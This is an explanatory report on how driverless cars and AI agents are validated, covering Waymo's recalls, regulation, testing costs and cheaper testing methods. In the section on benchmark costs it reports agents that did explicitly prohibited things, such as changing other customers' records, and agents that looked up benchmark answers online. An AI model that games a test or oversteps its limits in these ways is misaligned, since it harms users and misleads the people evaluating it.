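Waymo has driven very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. However, that figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another vehicle hit him.

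Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault. But the human death rate includes deaths that careful drivers could not have prevented, so leaving these two crashes out would bias the comparison. With two deaths, the test needs about 580 million miles. Human drivers would average about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a count of two or three is too small to show whether the fleet is much safer than human drivers or about the same.

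This version of the test is slightly biased against Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's total includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Even a very safe fleet could easily fail the original test. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by the same 82% as injury crashes, they would still have about a 40% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

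The miles also come from many versions of the software. If there had been just ten versions and each had driven an equal share, each would have driven about 27 million miles. That is enough to assess each version's injury crash rate, because human drivers would have about 100 injury crashes over that distance, but it isn't enough to assess its fatality rate. Most of the driving was also on city streets, so it provides little evidence about safety on freeways.

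### What the tests missed

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). By November 2026, its cars used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix passed signs closing freeway ramps and drove into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

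Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant installing a software update in its own cars. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June. In early November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. California's DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported.

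Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car responded to an officer's directions at a junction before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

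That statement helps explain how the cars could have this fault and still have such a good crash record. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone doesn't raise the collision rate, even if workers were standing a few feet away. This is a hazard without an accident, as the first section defines those terms. Waymo's criteria on traffic rules and high-severity situations should cover such cases, but only if engineers have thought of the right scenarios or found them on the road.

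Mileage is also a poor measure of experience with closed lanes. A car can drive thousands of freeway miles without encountering an unusual arrangement of cones, and if it mishandles one, every other car running the same software may make the same mistake. This is probably why the entries came in batches. To show that the software mishandles fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a failure. Those closures would have to be varied, because a hundred cars passing the same one would provide little more evidence than a single car.

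#### The school buses

An earlier fault shows how an update can break behaviour that used to work. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars were designed to keep out of the way of buses as well. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this software, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

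According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a fix had reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations, but no collisions had occurred. The rule about keeping clear of buses predated the release and had caused no known problem of this kind, so testers focused on what had changed could easily have overlooked it.

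Waymo deployed the fix after "successful validation", according to the recall report. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it was in place, according to Claims Journal. The construction-zone update also failed to prevent further incidents. In both cases, Waymo may have shown that the new software handled situations already encountered, while the software still made errors in similar ones. The public evidence doesn't settle this, because Waymo has not published the tests it used to approve either fix.

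Before ordering the school bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. This comparison helps estimate the added risk, but human benchmarks have a weakness. A company could beat the human average while its cars kept breaking the law in a predictable way, and parents and police may reasonably expect a machine to stop every time.

#### A flooded road

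In April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. That same day Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

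Restricting the operational domain was much quicker than fixing the software, and probably more reliable, since a car that avoids flood-prone roads doesn't need to judge the depth of the water. But restrictions depend on good weather forecasts and maps, and frequent ones cost the company revenue by reducing the service it can sell.

Despite these failures, the 82% reduction in injury crashes still stands, and Waymo's evidence supports the claim that its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The evidence gives much weaker support to claims about particular situations, especially new or uncommon ones. Not every incident was harmless, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

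### Tesla's thinner evidence

Tesla has published much less evidence that outsiders can use to judge its robotaxis. It started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising from the front seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Texas had no permit process like California's when the service started, so Tesla could launch without submitting comparable evidence to the state.

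The company's best-known safety statistics compare the distance between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software with the US average. They measure how well the driver and the software do together, and provide little evidence about driverless safety, because a person was supposed to be watching and could take over. The two figures also cover different mixes of roads and ages of car, and use slightly different methods of counting crashes.

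US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. Tesla had the agency withhold the crash descriptions in its 2025 reports on the Austin service as confidential business information. Outsiders could count the crashes but often couldn't tell whether the robotaxi had hit something or was stopped when another car hit it. Waymo lets the agency publish its descriptions.

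This doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis are more dangerous than Waymo's, and Tesla may have good internal evidence. But a record of few unsupervised miles can't support a strong safety claim, even if it includes no injury crashes. If a company drove a million unsupervised miles without an injury crash, the rule of three would put its true rate below 3 per million miles, only slightly better than the human rate of 3.8 in Waymo's comparison. To do even this calculation for Tesla, an outsider would need the number of unsupervised miles and a full account of the crashes.

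### What regulators now require

The test mileage California requires is far too low to show that a car is safe. A company that drove the required 100,000 miles, half of them without a safety driver, and had no crashes could claim only that its crash rate was below 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the reported human rate. Makers of heavy vehicles must test for 500,000 miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*), which would lower that limit to 300. Test mileage can expose an unsafe system, but the rest of the safety case has to show that a system is safe.

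California's new rules also deal with some problems that test miles don't reveal. According to the California DMV, emergency officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone, and autonomous vehicles must then stay out or leave. This would help during a fire or police operation if officials declare the zone in time and the cars respond correctly.

The United Nations rules adopted on 24 June 2026 rely much less on a fixed distance. A manufacturer must prepare a safety case and have a safety management system, meaning internal procedures for finding and controlling risks. It must let auditors examine that system, which could give them information that Waymo's paper leaves out, such as the targets and who can change them. The manufacturer must also show that its simulators and other test tools are credible, which addresses the danger that a simulator gives precise but wrong answers. After its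 vehicles enter service, it must keep monitoring them.

The rules take two legal forms because countries approve vehicles differently. In Europe, an authority must approve a model before its maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates and can order recalls afterwards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but don't include a driving test for software, so states decide whether to require one.

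Congress has tried for years to write national rules. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never did. A new version, which a House subcommittee advanced in February 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case. It would also raise the annual sales limit for vehicles exempt from federal standards, such as those without a steering wheel, from 2,500 to 90,000 per manufacturer. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

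The main dispute is over who should judge the safety case. The 2026 bill would keep self-certification, so a company could launch without a federal official first agreeing that its evidence was sufficient. Supporters argue that advance approval would be slow, and that more people would die during the delay if the cars are safer than human drivers. Critics reply that a company under pressure to launch shouldn't judge its own evidence.

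Waymo's experience gives each side some support. Its Safety Board approved software with serious faults, and two of its fixes appear to have been inadequate, so internal review clearly does not catch everything. But California reviews applications before issuing permits, and that did not prevent the construction-zone incidents either. The state helped most clearly afterwards, when it could see that the problem had returned and had the power to take the cars off the freeway. A federal system that kept self-certification would need the same information and power to act as quickly. NHTSA opened its school bus inquiry about a year after the fix, which suggests that the federal system does not yet have them.

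## Why can most AI projects not afford comparable validation?

Waymo raised $16 billion in one funding round and can spread the cost of its safety evidence over thousands of cars. Most AI projects have a few developers and far fewer paying users than Waymo. They may struggle to pay for thousands of test runs, and checking the results usually costs more than the runs.

### What the test runs cost

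The best public data on the price of testing AI is for agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. Researchers usually test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to score each attempt. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies how people test AI, collected prices for running many benchmarks in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026).

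The largest example is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. The runs, each a complete attempt at a task, cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each on average. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails at most once in 1,000 runs takes 3,000 runs without a failure, which would cost about $5,500 at that price. Showing that it fails at most once in a million takes three million runs without a failure, or about $5.5 million. Neither figure includes the cost of checking whether each attempt was right.

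Costs vary widely around the average. Running one agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost from $7.80 to $2,829. A set of 50 software problems cost up to $1,600, or $32 an attempt. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, cost about $9,500, or $475 a paper.

Short tasks on newer models are much cheaper. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in simulated business software, such as changing a customer's order. Running all 555 once cost $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $191 with Claude Opus 5, excluding the cost of the models that played the customer and graded the replies. For a broader mix of tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported average costs between $0.21 and $2.75 for strong models in July, so $1.84 is still a reasonable figure for harder work.

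| Type of task | Cost per attempt | One failure in 1,000 | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business software, GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.009 | $26 | $26,000 |
| Business software, Claude Opus 5 | $0.34 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | $5,500 | $5.5 million |
| Software problems, most expensive agent | $32 | $96,000 | $96 million |
| Replicating a research paper (includes grading) | $475 | $1.4 million | $1.4 billion |

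These sums are for an agent that never fails, but the agents in these tests fail often. The best system that Banerjee and colleagues tested completed an average of 85.5% of the tasks over three rounds, but only 78.2% of them in all three. Many failures only leave a job unfinished. But when a task explicitly prohibited something, such as changing another customer's records, the sixteen systems did it anyway in 8.8% of attempts. At that rate, a tester would expect to see a violation after about 11 attempts, which would usually cost a few dollars in total. Showing that an agent is unsafe is therefore often cheap, and a project faces the large costs only when its agent is good enough to pass.

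Agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score fell from 60% on single attempts to 25% when it had to complete the same task correctly in all eight attempts. Repeating every run eight times would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000. A project that tests 3,000 separate cases drawn from its own use doesn't have to pay for eight runs of each, because the sample already includes this variation.

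A team partly chooses what a test run costs, because it sets how much the agent may spend on each task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that an agent's score can rise with that limit. If the team tests with a high limit and lowers it after launch, the product it sells is different from the one it tested.

### Why a benchmark is only a stand-in

With only 555 tasks, a tester would have to repeat each one about 5,400 times to reach the three million attempts needed to test for one failure in a million, which looks affordable in the first row of the table. Those attempts would measure very precisely how the agent handles the 555 tasks but give little evidence of how it would handle the next request from a real customer.

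Results from one set of tasks often don't carry over to another. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) uses 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. The best combination of model and agent software scored 64 out of 100, but the same model scored 53 in a different company's agent software. Average scores ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources. A project that relies on a published average could therefore be badly wrong about how well its own system will perform.

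Benchmark scores also measure whether a system completes a task, not whether it avoids harm. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, and others that searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the problem. According to the Hugging Face article, an agent that did nothing would have passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of one airline benchmark. So a project needs test cases from its own use and its own definition of a harmful failure, and both cost more than the benchmark runs.

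### Why the rest of the bill is so high

Many projects have no specification to test against and no clear limit on what users will ask. In one *AlphaEval* task, an agent picks six of 24 job applicants to interview. Agents did two to three times better on explicit criteria, such as five years' experience with Python, than on criteria such as "strong leadership potential". Part of the difficulty is that nobody has defined the right answer. If two experienced recruiters disagree about an applicant, more test runs won't establish the agent's error rate.

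When a right answer exists, it may take an expert to recognise it. If an expert charged $90 an hour and took 20 minutes to check each run (both figures are invented), grading 3,000 runs would cost $90,000, about 16 times as much as running the agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or on trial. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, had no public data to test on, so it needed months to collect and label cases.

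That team also had no quick way to see its agent's mistakes, some of which appeared only later as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. A good simulator would help, but most projects don't have one. Banerjee and colleagues could reset a fake database after every attempt, but a company that tests an agent on its live payment system may cause the losses it wants to prevent. Physical products are even harder to test. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), 1,800 simulated robot episodes cost $4,936, or $2.74 each, but an evaluation that loaded software onto real circuit boards took about 100 hours of human work.

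Small projects also have few users to share the cost of validation, yet by the cost formula given earlier, they need as much evidence as large projects that work to the same standard. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 43% of deployed agents served only hundreds of users. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), written by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, gives an extreme example of a large European carmaker whose employees create 300 small AI apps a week on an internal platform. Running each app 3,000 times at $1.84 per run would cost about $1.7 million a week, though some of the apps may have only a handful of users.

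AI products change often, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A team that edited its prompt every week and repeated the $5,500 test each time would spend about $287,000 a year, even if grading were free. Routine testing during development adds to that cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass through a software benchmark can cost more than $2,200, and a team may need dozens of passes.

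Checking whether a new version is better on average takes fewer runs than finding a rare failure. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, estimated that detecting one model upgrade on its test task would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113. But 21 runs would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs. The upgrade also helped one agent more than twice as much as the others, so a team can't assume that someone else's result applies to its own product.

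Some changes happen without the team's knowledge. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, which outside suppliers usually run and update. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that one change to OpenAI's interface broke several agents. Waymo decides when its cars get new software, but a small company that uses a supplier's model may not know that its validation evidence is out of date.

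Some projects also cannot find people qualified to do the validation. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, from the German AI research centre DFKI, lists a shortage of qualified staff among the barriers to growth. Validating a triage model, for instance, requires someone who can recognise a dangerous ranking and someone who can design a fair sample, and a small team may have neither.

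### What companies do in practice

Surveys suggest that most companies with AI products do far less than these calculations require. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark of their own, a curated set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. In the accompanying survey, 74% of those who described their methods had people check the agent's output, and 52% had a model judge it, often alongside people. Many teams also limited what the agent could do, and 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

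Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI companies from a start-up accelerator in late 2025 and early 2026:

| Practice or view | Companies (of 27) |
|---|---|
| No explicit criteria for judging the product | 7 |
| Only a small set of sample cases, checked by hand | 9 |
| Structured test data with automated testing | 3 |
| Developers test as a side task | 19 |
| Dedicated testers | 5 |
| Rely entirely on users' feedback after release | 3 |
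| Little confidence that a new version is better than the old one | 17 |

Both samples are small. Pan and colleagues recruited heavily through their own professional networks, and Lu and colleagues received replies from only 54% of the companies they invited. Practice may also have improved since then. But if 17 of 27 companies have little confidence that an update is an improvement, few of them are likely to know how often their product fails dangerously.

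The surveys don't show that lack of money is the reason. Only four of the 27 companies named safety or compliance among their main technical challenges, while 16 named inconsistent output. Perhaps most of the companies make products that can do little harm, or perhaps the harm falls on people who can't make the companies pay for it.

### What would the EU AI Act cost a small company?

Cost estimates in euros come mostly from a long dispute over the cost of complying with the EU AI Act. They are an imperfect guide to validation costs because much of the money would go to procedures and documents. A company could spend €300,000 on procedures and documents and still lack the 30,000 graded cases that the hospital in the earlier example needed.

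The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance costs at up to about €10,000 for companies that already follow standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. CEPS, the think tank that led a supporting study for the Commission, estimated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that a company without a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it builds and checks its products) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

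Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, used numbers from the same study to argue that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that the €31 billion was a gross exaggeration. Mueller seemed to have applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, although only about 10% of systems would be high-risk and many companies already did part of the work. Counting only the high-risk systems would alone reduce the total to about €3 billion. CEPS also suspected that the €400,000 came from adding two of its own figures, €330,000 and €71,400.

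The dispute over small companies is about whether they already have a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said that his figure included the cost of such a system. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI systems already had one, so counting it would be "misleading". Their claim is plausible for an established maker of medical devices but much less so for a five-person start-up with its first high-risk product. The higher estimates are probably closer to the start-up's actual costs.

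Newer figures haven't settled the matter. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000. The upper figure appears to combine €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff with €300,000 of annual operating costs, which are not really initial costs. An outside assessor's fee would be a small part of this. BSI, a certification company, was still seeking approval for this work when it published its price list, *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). At its rates, the application, five days on the quality system and the minimum three days on documents, data and models would cost about €31,600. Very small companies would pay 20% less. More complex products would take longer to assess, but most stand-alone high-risk systems don't need an outside assessor.

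The number of companies affected is uncertain too. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 142 of 559 German AI start-ups, or 25.4%, as high-risk. It judged each start-up by its riskiest use, so a company with one high-risk product and three ordinary ones counted as high-risk. Because the Commission's estimate was a share of applications, not companies, the German result doesn't by itself show that the Commission was wrong.

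ActuIA reported a survey about the draft law in which compliance costs for half of the start-ups fell between €160,000 and €330,000, and half did not know whether they could afford compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) states that there are "no reliable calculations" of the actual cost because most of the Act did not yet apply. The postponed high-risk rules still do not apply. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission also proposed letting small and medium-sized companies use the simplified quality management rules previously reserved for the very smallest companies, which would make the older estimates less relevant.

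### Cannot pay, will not pay or need not pay

Teams that say "we can't afford it" may lack the money, lack an incentive to validate, or have sensibly decided against it. Three hypothetical projects show the difference. For each, evidence for a failure rate of one in 1,000 would cost $95,500 at the prices above ($5,500 for the runs and $90,000 for expert grading).

A charity with a budget of $60,000 a year wants an agent to advise patients with a rare disease on adjusting their medicines. A wrong answer could kill someone. The charity cannot pay for the test, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would probably be far too high anyway.

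A debt collector with $50 million in revenue uses an agent to send a million letters a year. If the agent sends one letter in 200 to a person who owes nothing, and each mistake costs that person $500 in time and worry, the harm is $2.5 million a year. If each mistake also leads to a complaint that costs the company $5, the company loses $25,000 a year. It can easily pay $95,500 for the test but has little financial reason to.

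If a small office uses an agent to summarize 10,000 meetings a year, and one summary in 100 contains an error that costs $20 to fix, the errors cost $2,000 a year. Spending $95,500 to learn more about them would be a waste, even if the office could afford it.

The debt collector differs from the office because its test would be worth the price if the company had to bear all the harm. Reducing mistakes to one letter in 1,000 would prevent $2 million of harm a year, and the test would show whether the company had managed it. In such cases the useful remedies are liability, regulation or a demanding customer, since cheaper tests alone would leave the company with little reason to act on the results.

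Large AI developers can't plausibly claim that they can't afford compliance either. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that proposed EU duties for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building one. The estimate was for a draft law and covered far less than proof that dangerous failures are rare.

### Should a project that cannot afford validation be deployed?

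One objection is that nobody should deploy a product without the validation its risks require, whatever the developer's budget. A restaurant that can't afford a fire exit isn't allowed to open, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous when a charity recommends it. The objection seems right about the charity's agent as described. If the charity can't show that the advice is safe enough, it shouldn't give patients that advice.

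But the risk depends on the use as well as the software. The charity could have the agent prepare questions for the patient's pharmacist. The pharmacist would still decide on the dose, and most mistakes would waste a little time. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents in this way. One agent investigates faults in computer systems and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change anything itself.

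How much evidence a project needs also depends on what people would do without the project. Suppose a clinic has too few staff at weekends, and one urgent test result in 20 goes unnoticed until Monday. By the rule of three, 60 urgent cases without a miss would support the claim that an AI agent misses no more than one in 20. Running and grading those cases at $31.84 each would cost about $1,900. If a regulator demanded evidence that the agent misses no more than one in 10,000, testing would cost about $955,000, and the clinic would probably keep missing one result in 20. The cheaper test is enough only if the agent adds no new danger, for instance by making the staff less careful on weekdays.

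A strict rule would also favour large companies, which can afford evidence that their smaller rivals can't. The Hugging Face article warns of a similar problem in research, where academic groups and journalists already struggle to pay for independent tests. This is a good reason to make evidence cheaper, including by sharing results, but it doesn't justify letting small companies expose people to more danger.

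Bonefeld-Dahl gives an example of how such a rule can stop a project. Animals kept setting off a factory's safety light barriers at night and stopping production, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell them apart from people. The manufacturer abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require, including technical documents, evidence about bias, security tests and monitoring after launch. The camera needed strong evidence that it recognised people, because mistaking a person for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running. The rule worked as intended if the cost of producing that evidence stopped the project, since the light barriers already protected the workers. But if the other requirements stopped it, the factory went on losing production with no gain in safety.

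## Can cheaper tests give the same assurance?

The factory that gave up on its AI camera might have finished the project if the evidence had cost less. Researchers have found ways to reduce most of the costs. Simulators can produce more dangerous situations per hour, smaller benchmarks need fewer runs, AI models can grade results in place of experts, and search programs can look for failures automatically. Some of the savings are very large, but most of these methods achieve them partly by measuring something easier than how often the system fails dangerously. Accelerated simulation does measure that rate, provided that the simulator is realistic enough.

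### Accelerated simulation

Most test miles reveal little because nothing dangerous happens on them. With importance sampling, testers create rare dangerous situations more often than they occur, then reweight the results to estimate the true failure rate. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is the average of F(x) × P(x)/Q(x):

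failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. A tester simulates 1,000 trips and adds a sharp cut-in to half of them, so about 50 trips end in a crash. The tester weights each crash by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is one in 100,000, with a margin of error of about 26%. Ordinary simulation would need more than five million trips to be as precise.

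The method works this well only if the tester knows where the failures are. Suppose the car also crashes on one ordinary trip in 50,000, which triples its true crash rate. The 500 ordinary trips in the test would include no such crash 99% of the time, and the tester would report the old crash rate with the same small margin of error. If one of those trips did end in a crash, its weight would be about 2, and the estimated crash rate would jump to one in 500.

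A wrong P(x) is just as harmful. If sharp cut-ins really happen on one trip in 2,000, the original estimate is five times too low.

#### The 2023 result

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) shows how much test driving can be avoided. The researchers trained a neural network to choose when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, while the rest of the traffic behaved normally. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed on about one 400-metre drive in 6.3 million in normal traffic, and on one in 310 when the network intervened. Once the researchers reweighted the results to account for the interventions, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the tests.

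Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives on average instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes had become 20,000 times more common, but the reduction in drives was only about a tenth as large because some crashes carried much larger weights than others.

The method reduced testing by about as much at a simulated urban roundabout, and by far more on two test tracks where a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual vehicles. Estimating the car's crash rate took 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, more than 100,000 times fewer than ordinary testing would have needed.

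The car in the highway simulation was fairly safe, with about 0.6 crashes per million miles compared with 1.9 for the average American driver, although the simulated highway was simpler than real roads. The simulation varied the road layout and the other vehicles but left out hazards such as bad weather. The estimate is unbiased only if Q(x) is also above zero for every situation in which the car could really crash. If the car would drive into floods, a simulator that never produces a flooded road doesn't meet this condition.

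#### The Michigan study

In October 2026 the University of Michigan group behind the *Nature* paper published a test of a complete driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* (2026) gives the results.

Their simulator imitates inattentive people by making each driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted how often each kind of human error occurred until the crashes resembled real statistics. The match confirms that the adjustment worked, but not that the simulator can predict how people would react to a driverless car that behaves unlike any human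 driver.

The researchers tested Autoware in two ways. The first resembled a driving exam with 14 skills, where a single collision meant failing that skill. Autoware passed six. It collided in 79% of the cases in which someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk. It also failed unprotected left turns, though it collided in only 3% of them.

The second test used importance sampling to estimate Autoware's overall crash rate from about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban circuit. The estimate was about 3,000 crashes per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them.

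Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, too often to test how efficient the method is for a safe car. At that rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have produced about 30 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would need ten million miles to have that many. The 2023 results suggest that the method can still save a great deal of testing when crashes are rare, although those tests did not include a commercial driverless car.

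A good automated driver may also fail in situations that most human drivers handle. The simulator rates how dangerous a move is by estimating how likely it is to make a human-like driver crash. This makes sense for cut-ins, which are hard for everyone, but it is less helpful for finding faults like Waymo's failure to recognise closed lanes, which most human drivers would notice.

The simulation was still good at exposing bugs. In one roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another vehicle edged into its path from a particular angle. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a car facing a red light, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting what other drivers would do.

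The researchers also ran a small trial on a physical track, mainly to show that their methods work there. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left in front of it and five with a dummy child crossing the road. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten.

#### Why a list of scenarios is not enough

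Many developers test against a list of difficult scenarios without estimating how often each one occurs. A car that passes 98% of them might crash every day or once in a century, depending on how often the other 2% occur on the road.

A list also can't cover every variation, so testers have to assume that a car that passes one case would pass similar ones. The Michigan driving exam assigns each skill a confidence level that depends on this kind of assumption. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked a related assumption, that a system that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions of it. This was false for most of the eight open-source autopilots they tested. When an autopilot has more room, it may choose a different manoeuvre, which may fail.

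Li and colleagues also criticise tests that no car could pass, such as one where a vehicle cuts in too close for any brakes to prevent a crash. They conclude that current methods can't provide strong enough guarantees, and recommend designing autopilots to behave more consistently. Commercial systems may already be more consistent than the open ones. But their analysis covers only normal operating conditions, which exclude temporary construction sites, so even an autopilot that met its standards could have had Waymo's problem.

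*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce road testing for assisted and automated driving. It found that every approach had a missing step or another substantial shortcoming, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. A subsidiary of the car-parts maker Continental funded the review. Such a company would gain from cheaper tests, which makes the negative conclusion more credible.

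### Smaller benchmarks

Developers can often compare AI models using a small part of a benchmark. The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs reports that for static tests, in which a model answers fixed questions, researchers have cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking the models in nearly the same order. One method reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated each model's score with an error of about 2%.

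Agent benchmarks shrink much less, by a factor of about 2 to 3.5. They often start with only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and an agent's results depend on both the model and the software around it.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and saved about $450 per agent across six benchmarks. These tasks are the most useful for telling agents apart, because a task's value for that purpose is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an agent passes it. This value is highest when p is 50%, and only 1/250 as large when p is 99.9%.

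The small test largely preserved the full test's rankings. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, and never fell below 0.87. Choosing the subset at random was riskier, since an unlucky draw could lower the correlation to 0.54.

The shorter tests predicted rankings better than scores. For the best selection methods, R², a measure of how well a small test predicts actual scores, was 0.90 in the easiest setting but fell to 0.65 when the agents ran on software that was new to the methods. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the shorter tests for claims about absolute ability.

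A claim that failures are rare depends on the actual failure rate, which a ranking of agents doesn't show. Suppose three agents cause harm once in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs, respectively. If all three became ten times more dangerous, their ranking would stay the same. The filter also removes tasks that nearly every agent passes, and an occasional failure on one of those may be what a safety tester most needs to see. By the rule of three, a perfect score on the 100-question test would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 3%.

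Tests designed around risk can have the same problem. In *MemRiskBench* (2026), a reduced set of tasks that still covered the different types of risk scored only 0.345 for detecting high-risk models. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) warns that heavy pruning may drop rare but important cases. It also notes that someone could choose the subset afterwards to favour a particular model, and recommends publishing the selection method before testing.

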